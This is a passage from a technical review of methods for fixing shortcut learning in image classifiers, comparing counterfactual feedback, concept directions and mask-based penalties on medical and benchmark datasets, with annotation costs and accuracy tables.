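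Slany and colleagues tested this on chest and abdomen scans and on two types of clothing, without planting a shortcut in either dataset. The method started with 100 labelled images and chose 100 more for feedback. On the scans, the best accuracy was 96.0% with no counterexamples, 95.4% with one per correction, 94.5% with three and 96.8% with five. The explanations didn't improve consistently either. They report that CAIPI reduces labelling effort by about 80%, but the results without counterexamples were about as good, so the saving comes from choosing informative images to label. There is little reason to collect explanation corrections unless the model has a shortcut to correct.

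None of the CAIPI studies covered here reports a time per click. Based on Bearman and colleagues' figures for clicking on objects, two clicks would take about 3.3 seconds, plus the time the dermatologist needs to study the highlighted pieces.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that classified ovarian follicles in images of rat tissue as "primordial" or "growing". Pathologists tell the two apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger too. Counterfactuals showed that the model was using size, which heat maps had not revealed. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the software enlarged it without adding any cells. Clicking on pieces of the image could not have solved this problem, because nobody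 can outline a follicle's size separately from the follicle.

The method needs a trained classifier, a generator that makes counterfactuals, and a teacher, which can be a person, another network or, in principle, a vision-language model. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give the following procedure:

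1. **Generate.** For each image with label $y$, pick a different class and edit the image until the classifier predicts that class.
2. **Ask.** Show the teacher the original and the edited image, and ask whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. **Add.** If it hasn't, the counterfactual is "false". Add it to the training data with its original label $y$. If it has, discard the counterfactual.
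4. **Retrain.** Train the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

The edits have to be visible changes that could occur in a real photograph. Otherwise, the software could change the prediction by adding noise too faint for a person to see, and the teacher would have nothing to judge. A generative model trained on similar images keeps the edits realistic. The 2023 version kept editing until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, because training on an image right on the decision boundary does little to move that boundary.

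With the bandage classifier, the generator might fade out the bandage on a benign lesion to change the prediction to "malignant". The dermatologist sees the same lesion and answers that the class hasn't changed, so the edited image enters the training data as benign. The generator might also add a bandage to a malignant lesion to change the prediction to "benign". The dermatologist gives the same answer, and the training data gains a malignant lesion with a bandage. That group had only ten images, and CAIPI could not add to it.

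The dermatologist doesn't have to name the shortcut or even notice that bandages are the problem. The generator decides what to change, and the dermatologist's answer shows whether that change should matter. Bender and colleagues found that the method still worked when the shortcut matched the label perfectly, leaving the rare groups empty, as in the data that Nauta and colleagues used.

### Feedback accuracy as a stopping rule

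Someone must also decide when to stop retraining. Accuracy on held-back images that share the shortcut can't settle this, so Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals, made from validation images, that the teacher accepts as real changes of class:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals the teacher accepts}}{\text{all counterfactuals the teacher judges}}$$

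Suppose the dermatologist judges 200 counterfactuals at each stage and accepts 40 before any correction, 150 after the first round, 170 after the second and 165 after the third. The scores are 0.20, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.825, so the engineer would keep the model from the second round.

In the 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on celebrity photographs whose brightness matched the label perfectly. As correction went on, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased test images rose, while ordinary validation accuracy fell. On images of colon tissue, feedback accuracy and unbiased test accuracy also peaked together.

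The score adds to the annotation work, since every candidate model produces its own counterfactuals and the teacher must judge each new set. It is also not independent evidence of a repair, because it relies on the same teacher and generator as the training. If the generator cannot draw bandages, for example, the score could be high while the classifier still depends on them.

### Results with 1,000 images

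In their main 2025 test, Bender and colleagues used five datasets. Four had 1,000 images each, and the shortcut matched the label in 98% of those images, which left about ten in each of two rare groups. The fifth, the follicle dataset, had 1,507 images and kept its natural proportions. Bender and colleagues report average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and shortcut.

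Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add worst-group accuracies. Both also worked on the 2025 paper, and the corrected models' averages are identical in the two papers, so this is not an independent replication. The table combines results from both papers, in percent, before and after correction.

| Dataset | What defines the class | Shortcut | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
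|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1 → 94.5 | 1.8 → 88.3 |
| Smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 → 79.6 | 7.3 → 51.2 |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7 → 79.1 | 38.2 → 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colouring that differs by hospital | 55.3 → 78.7 | 9.2 → 45.9 |
| Follicles | Layers of cells | Follicle size | 65.9 → 83.9 | 48.1 → 66.7 |

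The averages improved on every dataset, and on Square the correction was nearly complete. On the other datasets, the worst group still scored well below the average. On Camelyon17, the corrected model still misclassified more than half of the images in its worst group.

Camelyon17 is also the only dataset where another method had a higher average accuracy. RR-ClArC, which penalises the model's sensitivity to a concept direction, averaged 81.3%, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.7%. RR-ClArC was given perfect labels for which hospital each image came from, and Bender and colleagues argue that such labels put their own method at a disadvantage. But their method also had information that a real project would lack, because its teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the shortcut.

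The gain on Follicles depends on the original model's accuracy, which the 2025 paper reports as 65.9% and Delzer and Bender report as 72.5%. The higher figure reduces the improvement from 18 points to about 11. Delzer and Bender also found that a much simpler method, retraining only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, came close on average accuracy (82.7%) and had a higher worst-group accuracy (70.8%). That method needs someone to know the shortcut and record whether each follicle is large or small, but this is also a yes/no label.

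Delzer and Bender also tested dataset versions in which the shortcut was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other, similar to the bandage data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 12.0% to 78.0% on Square, from 1.0% to 84.4% on Smiling and from 40.6% to 67.9% on Blond. On Camelyon17, the only medical dataset of the four, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. They could not find the cause because they lacked the pathology expertise to judge the quality of the counterfactuals.

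### Random verdicts and weaker generators

To check that the teacher's answers mattered, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. They used Square with a weaker shortcut and ran one round. The oracle, a human teacher and a teacher that used masks all improved the model, but random answers reduced its performance to chance level.

This shows that bad verdicts can ruin a model. It is less conclusive about how much good verdicts help, because a random teacher adds many mislabeled images to the training data. In a separate comparison, using images varied by the same diffusion model, without any feedback, raised the average on Square only from 51.1% to 54.9% and left three of the five datasets unchanged. Extra images alone therefore don't explain the gains. It is still unclear how many mistakes the method can tolerate, because no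 teacher tested was wrong only occasionally, such as one time in ten.

The choice of generator mattered just as much. The main results used SCE, which smooths the classifier's gradients, tries to change one feature at a time, and looks for several different edits of each image. Bender and colleagues repeated the test with three older generators.

| Dataset | Original model | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
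|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE did almost as well as SCE on the copyright tag but brought no improvement on the other two datasets. Bender and colleagues say that some older generators are biased towards features that occupy few pixels, which could explain why a small tag was easier than a whole background. None of the three improved the Camelyon17 model, and two made it worse. A project with an unsuitable generator could therefore pay for thousands of correct verdicts without improving its model.

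### How cheap the verdicts are

A yes/no verdict seems to be the easiest feedback for an expert to give. In the main results, however, a trained oracle gave all the verdicts, rather than people. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone with the unbiased data needed to train an oracle should train the classifier on those data instead.

In the 2025 paper, people acted as teachers only on Square, where the task is to tell whether a small square has become brighter or darker. The 2023 paper has somewhat broader evidence from human teachers. A person judged follicle counterfactuals in three rounds of 100. After that, the edits changed the cells and not just the size, but this result is only visual because there was no unbiased test set. On the celebrity photographs with altered brightness, human and oracle teachers gave similar results.

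The published counts of verdicts vary widely:

- The human teacher for the follicles judged 300 counterfactuals.
- The oracle for the celebrity photographs judged 500 per round for up to five rounds, or twelve with the strongest shortcut, which makes 2,500 to 6,000.
- Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so a dataset of 1,000 images needed about 4,000 verdicts from the oracle in a single round.

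None of these papers reports how long a human verdict takes. The 2023 paper calls judging pairs one by one time-consuming, particularly for experts, and the 2025 paper calls human feedback impractical for thousands of images. If each verdict took five seconds, 300 would take 25 minutes and 4,000 would take about five and a half hours.

Four verdicts per image take less time than a seven-second box only if each verdict takes less than 1.75 seconds. Compared with a 79-second outline, each verdict could take almost 20 seconds and still save time. Verdicts are therefore likely to take less time than careful outlines but not less than boxes, unless a few hundred verdicts are enough. The follicle experiment suggests that a few hundred might be enough, but it has no accuracy figures to confirm this.

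Computing time can cost more than the annotator's time. Someone must first train a generative model on the project's own images, and SCE then generates counterfactuals slowly. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) measured about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 4,000 take about 56 hours. Delzer and Bender found that the method needed the most computation of the five they compared, which is partly why they limited it to one round.

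Bender and Morik's own generator produces about 64 counterfactuals per second on Square and 12 on the celebrity photographs, which reduces those 56 hours to minutes. The models corrected with it were slightly less accurate than those corrected with SCE, at 91.9% on Square and 78.3% on Blond. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) continues this work and keeps the rule of adding false counterfactuals with their original label.

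Annotators can give fewer verdicts by judging many counterfactuals at once. In 2023, Bender and colleagues placed similar edits near each other on a two-dimensional map, and the annotator drew a box around each cluster of invalid ones. On the celebrity photographs, this gave results similar to those from individual verdicts, but it works only if the map separates valid edits from invalid ones.

Bender and Morik take the idea further by editing images along a fixed set of directions in a pretrained model. With $N$ directions, $M$ classifiers to correct and $K$ counterfactuals per direction, an annotator would need $N \times M \times K$ judgements to assess each counterfactual individually, but only $N$ to assess each direction once. For 20 directions, three classifiers and 50 counterfactuals per direction, that is 20 judgements instead of 3,000. Each would take longer, because the annotator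 has to look at several edited images to work out what the direction changes. The directions must also separate the shortcut from the feature that defines the class. This was easier on Square than it would usually be, because they had trained the underlying model to measure the brightness of the square and the background separately.

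## Describing a shortcut once with a concept direction

In Bender and Morik's method, an annotator judges an editing direction once, and the answer applies to every image edited that way. A concept direction similarly reduces annotation for a shortcut that somebody has already noticed. If the shortcut is a bandage, for example, the annotator sorts a sample of images by whether they contain one, and software represents the difference between the two groups as a single vector. A penalty based on that vector can then act on every training image. The annotator doesn't have to outline the shortcut, so the method also works for shortcuts without a clear outline, such as a scanner's tint.

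### Fitting the direction

Each layer of a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations $a(x)$. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, on the assumption that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Fitting one for bandages takes three steps:

1. **Label.** An annotator marks each image in a sample as having a bandage ($t = 1$) or not ($t = 0$).
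2. **Collect.** Software runs the images through the network and stores the activations at one chosen layer.
3. **Fit.** Software trains a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the two groups apart from their activations. The classifier's score is $h \cdot a(x) + b$, and its weights $h$ are the concept direction.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object to the third step. A classifier uses any activation that helps to separate the groups, including some that have nothing to do with bandages but help to cancel out other variation. Its weights can therefore point away from the change that a bandage actually causes. Their alternative, the pattern-based direction, measures how each activation varies with the label:

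$$h_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

With yes/no labels, this is the average activation of the images with a bandage minus the average of those without, and there are no settings to tune. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the average activation of all the images, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. This took about a second per direction on ResNet-50, compared with more than two minutes for an SVM.

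### A two-neuron example

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons. A bandage raises the first by 2 and doesn't affect the second. Lighting is unrelated to bandages, but it shifts both neurons by the same amount, +1 in bright photographs and −1 in dark ones. The four kinds of image then have these activations:

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| No bandage | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Bandage | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |

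The averages are (0, 0) without a bandage and (2, 0) with one, so the pattern-based direction is (1, 0), the same direction as the change a bandage causes.

The linear classifier with the widest margin points along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the pattern-based direction. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the lighting, so both images without a bandage score 0 and both with one score 2. But the bright image without a bandage and the dark image with one both score 1 along the pattern-based direction. The classifier's direction is therefore better for finding bandages, even though the pattern-based one better describes how they affect the network.

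### The penalty

To make the model insensitive to the direction, RR-ClArC, the method that did well on Camelyon17, adds a penalty to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $\nabla_a f$ measures how fast its output changes with each activation. The dot product with $h$ gives the rate of change when the activations move in the bandage direction. The penalty is zero if a small step in that direction leaves the output unchanged. It resembles the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, but uses one vector instead of a separate mask for each image.

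Two simple models show why the choice of direction matters. The first adds the two neurons together, so a bandage raises its output by 2. The second uses only the second neuron and ignores bandages completely. With both directions scaled to length 1, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are:

| Model | Gradient | Classifier's direction (0.71, −0.71) | Pattern-based direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
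| Uses the bandage | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the bandage | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The classifier's direction penalises the wrong model.

*Navigating Neural Space* compares pattern-based and SVM directions in real networks, using images with and without an artifact. The researchers inserted the artifact themselves, so they knew the true direction. The pattern-based direction was closer to the true one at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, on each of three datasets. As in the example, the SVM separated the images better.

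The pattern-based direction often led to better corrections too, but not always. With a timestamp added to some melanoma images, ResNet-18 classified 54% of test images correctly when they all had timestamps. The penalty raised this to 59% with the SVM's direction and 73% with the pattern-based one, but accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 82% and 76% respectively. The SVM's direction did better on the same network when the shortcut was the brightness of hand X-rays, raising accuracy from 48% to 73%, compared with 67% for the pattern-based direction.

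For real bandages, most of the evidence comes from attribution maps. The share of VGG16's attribution on the bandage fell from 51% to 46% with the SVM's direction and to 31% with the pattern-based one. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 lost only about five points of accuracy when the researchers pasted bandages onto test images, so there was little loss to correct. Neither direction reduced it for ResNet-18, and the pattern-based direction lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the pasted images from 82% to 79%.

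### How many labels it takes

Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples of the concept. They fitted directions in three networks trained on everyday photographs, varying the number of concept images and using an equal number of random images each time. The directions separated the two groups well once there were more than 60 images in each. They tested how well a direction recognises a concept, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty based on 60 examples would remove a shortcut.

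Earlier work often used somewhat fewer examples per concept. Many studies took their concepts from the Broden dataset, which has about 50 examples per concept on average, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026).

The number also depends on how easy the concept is to see. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used 70 images per concept with a melanoma classifier. Their directions were 80–90% accurate at recognising possible artifacts, such as rulers and dark corners, but only 60–75% accurate for medical concepts, such as irregular streaks. This is encouraging for correcting shortcuts, since many are easy to see.

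The images without the concept also matter, but they are usually easier to obtain. Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed and varied the number of random images, $N$. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that the variance of the fitted direction falls roughly as $1/N$, so doubling $N$ should halve it. Their experimental results on images, text and tables are broadly consistent with this.

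Extra random images help some fitting methods more than others. On the paper's fitted curves for one ResNet-50 layer, going from 60 to 300 random images reduces the variance by about 74% for the difference of averages, 45% for logistic regression and only 7% for an SVM-type hinge-loss classifier. For correcting a model, the paper recommends the difference of averages with as many random images as the available compute allows. More concept examples also made the direction more stable, but the paper doesn't give a minimum number.

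With only 60 concept images and 60 random ones, the direction can be very unstable. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the same concept images and repeatedly drew new random ones. For ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.40 with an SVM, an angle of about 66 degrees, and 0.82 with their own method, about 35 degrees. Neither figure includes the variation from choosing different concept images.

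Random images cause an extra complication when the concept is a common artifact. A quarter of the images in Koebler and colleagues' training set contain a bandage, so about a quarter of a random sample would too. This is fairly harmless for the difference of averages, because it makes the vector a quarter shorter without systematically changing its direction. But an SVM would have to separate bandaged images from other bandaged images, so an annotator should first remove the bandaged images from the random sample.

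A reasonable budget is therefore 60 images with the artifact and 60 without. At four seconds each, those 120 labels would take eight minutes, about as long as drawing boxes on 25 images. But the annotator also has to find the 60 images with the artifact. That means looking through about 240 images if one in four has a bandage, but about 6,000 images, which takes nearly seven hours, if the artifact appears in one in a hundred.

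### Ranking the images

A provisional direction can shorten that search. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a semi-automatic procedure that starts with a few known examples:

1. Fit a first direction $h$ to the images already known to contain the artifact.
2. Score every other image by its projection on the direction, $s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$, and sort the images from highest to lowest.
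3. Have a person check the top of the list and correct the labels.
4. Refit the direction with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

The person first sees the images most likely to contain the artifact. If 100 of 10,000 images contain it and the ranking is good, checking the first 200 might find nearly all of them. Pahde and colleagues don't report how many images anyone checked, so their results don't show how much checking the ranking avoided.

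The researchers report the quality of the ranking as average precision, which equals 1 if every image with the artifact ranks above every image without it, and falls when clean images are mixed in near the top. The table covers directions from four layers each of VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the best result from a single neuron in the same layers. Bandages, rulers and pacemakers are real artifacts, and the researchers added the other three.

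| Artifact | Direction, best layer | Direction, worst layer | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandage (skin) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Ruler (skin) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Black microscope border (skin) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Timestamp (endoscopy) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker (chest X-ray) | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Raised brightness (chest X-ray) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Bandages are very easy to find at any layer. Brightness is nearly as easy, even though no annotator could have outlined it. For pacemakers, the choice of layer determines whether the list is useful or saves little work.

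Average precision is also a better guide here than AUC. The worst timestamp ranking has an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. When few images have the artifact, ranking a small share of the clean images too high is enough to fill the top of the list with them.

The rankings also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Some of the highest-scoring images labeled as clean contained a ruler, a pacemaker or faint ink that earlier annotators had missed. However, Pahde and colleagues evaluated the rankings using the datasets' existing artifact labels. The results show how well a finished direction works, but the loop may need several rounds to produce one from a handful of examples.

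Labels for the whole dataset, combined with the class labels, also define the groups needed to measure worst-group accuracy and to apply simple remedies such as retraining the last layer on balanced groups.

### From a direction to masks

The same vector can also produce a mask for each image, for use with losses that need masks. Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching entry of $h$ to get its contribution to the image's bandage score. They then trace these contributions back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network one layer at a time. This produces a heat map of the artifact, which an automatic threshold turns into a yes/no mask.

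They compared the masks with exact ones for the two planted artifacts that have a location. For timestamps, the best intersection over union was 0.68, so the masks were rough but usable. For the microscope border, which is a black area around a circular view of the lesion, the overlap was at most 0.16, and only 0.04 at one layer. The networks responded to the edge of the circle, so the heat maps highlighted a thin ring and left out most of the black area.

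These masks may still be useful despite their low overlap, because the ring may be the part that the model relies on. Pahde and colleagues tested this by using the masks in the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. On VGG16, the automatic microscope masks and the exact masks both raised accuracy on images with the border from 25% to 73%. On ResNet-50, accuracy reached 43% with the automatic masks and 51% with the exact ones.

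### What the corrections achieved

Pahde and colleagues also compared these masks with the penalty on the direction itself. The table gives percent accuracy when every test image contains the artifact. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. Brightness has no masks because it affects the whole image.

| Network and artifact | Before | Automatic masks | Exact masks | Penalty on the direction |
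|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, microscope | 25 | 73 | 73 | 64 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 67 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| VGG16, brightness | 53 | – | – | 82 |
| ResNet-50, microscope | 28 | 43 | 51 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, timestamp | 62 | 76 | 82 | 96 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 44 | – | – | 79 |
| ViT, microscope | 27 | – | 59 | 31 |
| ViT, timestamp | 42 | – | 54 | 42 |
| ViT, brightness | 25 | – | – | 31 |

On ResNet-50, yes/no labels repaired the model much better than exact masks of every artifact. The label-based penalty nearly closed the accuracy gap between images with and without the artifact for timestamps and brightness, and accuracy on images without the artifact stayed within about a point of its original value. On VGG16, labels and masks worked about equally well against timestamps, but masks worked better against the microscope border.

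The penalty on the direction hardly helped ViT, even though it reduced the measured sensitivity to that direction to zero for all three artifacts, as intended. An artifact can shift a layer's activations in several directions at once, and a model whose output doesn't change along one fitted direction can still use the others. Zero sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, for much the same reason that a clean attribution map is weak evidence.

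The method also works on data other than images. Pahde and colleagues added one second of constant signal to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis. When the same signal appeared in every test recording, the model wrongly gave that diagnosis to 43% of the patients who didn't have it. The penalty on the direction reduced this to 9%, while masks of the affected second reduced it only to 32%.

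All of these artifacts were planted, and each appeared in a single class. The table has no results for real bandages or rulers, which vary more in appearance and might be harder to capture with one vector.

### Labelling a feature the model already has

A person can look through the features a model has already learned and mark the ones that represent artifacts, rather than collecting examples to fit a new direction. Each judgement covers every image in which the marked feature is active.

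The simplest feature to inspect is a single neuron, which is what Singla and Feizi used in *Salient ImageNet* (2022). The software shows the images that activate the neuron most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and a person decides whether the images share a valid feature or an artifact. Each person asked makes one judgement per neuron. Checking all 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50 at five seconds each would take almost three hours, so it makes sense to check only a shortlist. Pahde and colleagues group neurons by how the model uses them and inspect the outliers. In a melanoma classifier, this revealed neurons that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint.

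Several neurons may respond to the same artifact, so marking one leaves the others in place, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In the ranking tests, the best neuron did worse than the best direction for every artifact except the pacemaker. Pahde and colleagues used labelled images to pick that neuron, so the comparison doesn't show that a person could have found it without labels.

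In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues use principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, instead of single neurons. They consider only the top 128 components and rank them by how confidently the model classifies images that lie along each one. A person then judges the candidates, which would take less than eleven minutes for all 128 at five seconds each. Once the person marks a component as an artifact for some class, the correction stops it from adding to that class's score without retraining the model.

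However, a suitable component may not exist. The calculation finds variation of any kind, so bandages may be spread over several components or share one with a valid feature. A direction fitted to labelled bandages is at least based on the right concept.

Bontempelli and colleagues collect the same kind of feedback on prototypes, which are example patches that some networks store during training and compare with parts of an image to classify it. A person can mark a prototype as an artifact. A network with ten prototypes for each of two classes would need only 20 judgements. But the project must use this type of network from the start, whereas neurons and components are available in almost any classifier.

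### Where directions fail

**Layers.** A direction belongs to one layer, and the best layer isn't obvious in advance and can differ between tasks. With timestamps in VGG16, an early layer gave the best ranking but the worst masks, while a later one gave the best masks. Nicolson and colleagues found that directions for the same concept at neighbouring layers could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept counted for or against a class. Such complete disagreement was rare, but a project should still try several layers and keep some labelled images aside to choose between them.

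A concept direction can also partly represent a second concept that often appears with the first. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with synthetic images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The network had to recognise striped triangles, whatever their colour. It classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Yet red appeared to matter in a standard test of the "red" direction, because that direction also partly represented "triangle".

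The bandage data have the same structure, since almost all bandages appear beside benign lesions. If an annotator compares bandaged images with a random sample, the bandaged group will also have a larger share of benign lesions. The fitted direction will then include some of the features that make a lesion look benign, and the penalty will discourage the model from using those features. Taking both groups from the benign images removes this difference and requires no extra labels, because the class of every training image is already known.

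The choice of comparison images also affects accuracy. In their melanoma test, Nicolson and colleagues got accuracies of only 50–65% for the medical concepts when they used random comparison images, and 60–75% when they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

A concept direction can also encode where the concept appears in the image. If all the labelled bandages are on the left, the direction may represent "bandage on the left". Pahde and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only each channel's highest activation across all positions before fitting the direction.

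When a concept direction overlaps with valid features, removing it damages them too. One method skips retraining and subtracts the artifact's direction from the activations of every image. On VGG16, this lowered accuracy on skin images without the microscope border from 85% to 42%. Accuracy on those images was 84% with a variant that edits only the images that seem to contain the artifact, and 82% after retraining with the penalty.

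The two-neuron example suggests why retraining is safer. Suppose an irregular border on a lesion shifts the activations by (0.6, 0.8), while the bandage direction is (1, 0). In a model that adds the two neurons, the irregular border changes the output by 1.4. Subtracting the component along the bandage direction reduces that change to 0.8. Retraining can compensate by increasing the second neuron's weight, but subtraction alone leaves the weights unchanged. If the border had shifted only the first neuron, neither approach could have separated it from the bandage at that layer.

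When a dataset contains several shortcuts, each artifact needs its own direction. The skin-lesion images contain bandages, rulers, skin markers and reflections, so 120 labels for each would make 480. Each direction also needs a layer and a value of $\lambda$. Pahde and colleagues tried values from 10 to $5 \times 10^{12}$, and the ones they selected for different networks and artifacts covered that entire range, so tuning may take longer than labelling.

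**Unknown shortcuts.** Labeling can't begin until someone knows which shortcut to label. Pahde and colleagues look for candidates by grouping images by how the model reached its predictions and having people inspect the unusual groups. This revealed rulers in images of melanomas and bandages in images of benign moles.

The search can miss a shortcut that is too common to look unusual. In the heart recordings, the added signal affected half of one class, so those recordings formed a large, ordinary-looking group. The researchers could still find the signal because some of the neurons that responded to it stood out as unusual. Dividing the class into typical patterns of reasoning also revealed it, since one pattern, covering half of the recordings, depended on the signal. A group that does stand out may reflect a rare but genuine sign of disease, and distinguishing that from a shortcut can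 require a specialist.

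## Deciding how many examples to correct and which ones

An annotator who knows what the shortcut is still has to decide how many examples to correct. As noted earlier, Rao and colleagues improved attribution maps with boxes on only 25 images, and about 60 images of an artifact can be enough to fit a concept direction. Experiments that vary the number of corrections give less consistent results. A few dozen masks removed a simple planted shortcut, but with one group of text classifiers, correcting 5% of the examples often worked better than correcting 15%. The choice of examples, the training method and the accuracy of the corrections can all matter as much as the number.

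### Six methods with fewer and fewer masks

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on digit images and clothing images with a grey square in one corner. Each dataset has 60,000 training images, in which the shade of the square gives away the class, and 10,000 test images, in which the shade is random. Four of the methods penalise attribution on the square:

- the right-for-the-right-reasons loss with input gradients
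- the same loss with Grad-CAM maps
- the same loss with influence functions, which use second derivatives
- CDEP, Rieger and colleagues' own method, which measures how much a marked region contributes to the output

The fifth method, HINT, instead rewards attribution on the digit or garment. The sixth, like CAIPI, adds counterexamples in which random pixels replace the square.

With a correct mask for every training image, all six methods raised accuracy on the digits from 78.9% to between 96.6% and 99.1%. Their results differed more on the clothing images. Accuracy there was 58.3% without feedback and 89.4% with the input-gradient loss, which matched a network trained without any squares. Counterexamples and influence functions reached almost 88%, Grad-CAM and CDEP reached 77–79%, and HINT did not improve accuracy.

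Friedrich and colleagues then kept the masks for only a random subset of the images. Accuracy fell as the subset shrank, but the input-gradient loss needed only "a few dozen" masks to overcome the shortcut. At seven seconds each, 36 masks would take about four minutes to draw.

Counterexamples needed considerably more feedback than penalties, probably because a few added copies barely change the training set. If an annotator corrects 36 images and the software adds one copy of each, the shade of the square still matches the class in all 60,000 original images. A penalty can have a large effect with the same 36 masks because an engineer can increase its weight.

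A real project will probably need more than "a few dozen" corrected examples. The squares are all the same size and always in a corner, so 36 masks cover each position about nine times. Bandages vary far more in shape, colour and position. The researchers also tuned the weight of each penalty on the test images, where the shades are random, and a real project often can't do that.

Random selection also wastes no annotation effort when every image contains the artifact. If only one image in four does, as with the bandages in Koebler and colleagues' study, a random sample of 36 would include about 27 images with nothing to mark. Choosing only images that contain the artifact, for example from a ranking by concept direction, would be better.

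The benchmark also tests a more realistic case, in which the network trains on labels alone for 50 epochs (passes through the data) before feedback begins. Every method except CDEP and influence functions could still repair the network. Most methods required modest extra computation. Training took about twice as long as usual with counterexamples, about five times as long with the input-gradient loss, and 11 to 13 times as long with influence functions.

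### Incomplete and misplaced masks

All of these results are for correct masks. To imitate careless annotators, Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered only half of the correct region, and masks that covered a small rectangle touching neither the square nor the object. The misplaced masks contain no useful information, so they should leave accuracy unchanged. The table shows the change in accuracy on the clothing images, in percentage points, compared with no feedback.

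| Method | Correct masks | Half masks | Misplaced masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

The input-gradient loss kept over three quarters of its gain with half masks, and nearly all of it on the digits. An annotator using this loss can therefore work quickly, even if the masks are incomplete. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit on both datasets, because half of the square remained in every corrected copy and still indicated the class. HINT did much better with half masks of the garment than with whole ones, which the researchers don't explain.

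CDEP gained 12.2 points from masks in the wrong place. On the digits, it gained 17.8 points from misplaced masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so their location hardly mattered. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this basic check. A team using CDEP could easily credit its annotators with an improvement that didn't depend on what they marked.

With influence functions, by contrast, misplaced masks could be much worse than no masks. They reduced accuracy by 37 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25 points across five runs. Training probably collapsed in some of those runs.

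### Why the skin-lesion classifier did not improve

None of the six methods improved accuracy on the ISIC skin-lesion images, even with all the masks. The original network classified 88.4% of patch-free test images correctly. The corrected networks scored between 87.5% and 88.4%, except the one corrected using influence functions, which fell to 80.3%.

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the images contain other shortcuts. After they penalised the network for relying on the patches, some attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which they hadn't known about. There is no reason to expect a network that switches from patches to dark corners to become more accurate, and more masks of the patches wouldn't prevent the switch.

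The test set is also poorly suited to showing an improvement because it has no malignant lesions with patches. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, might have revealed differences between the six methods.

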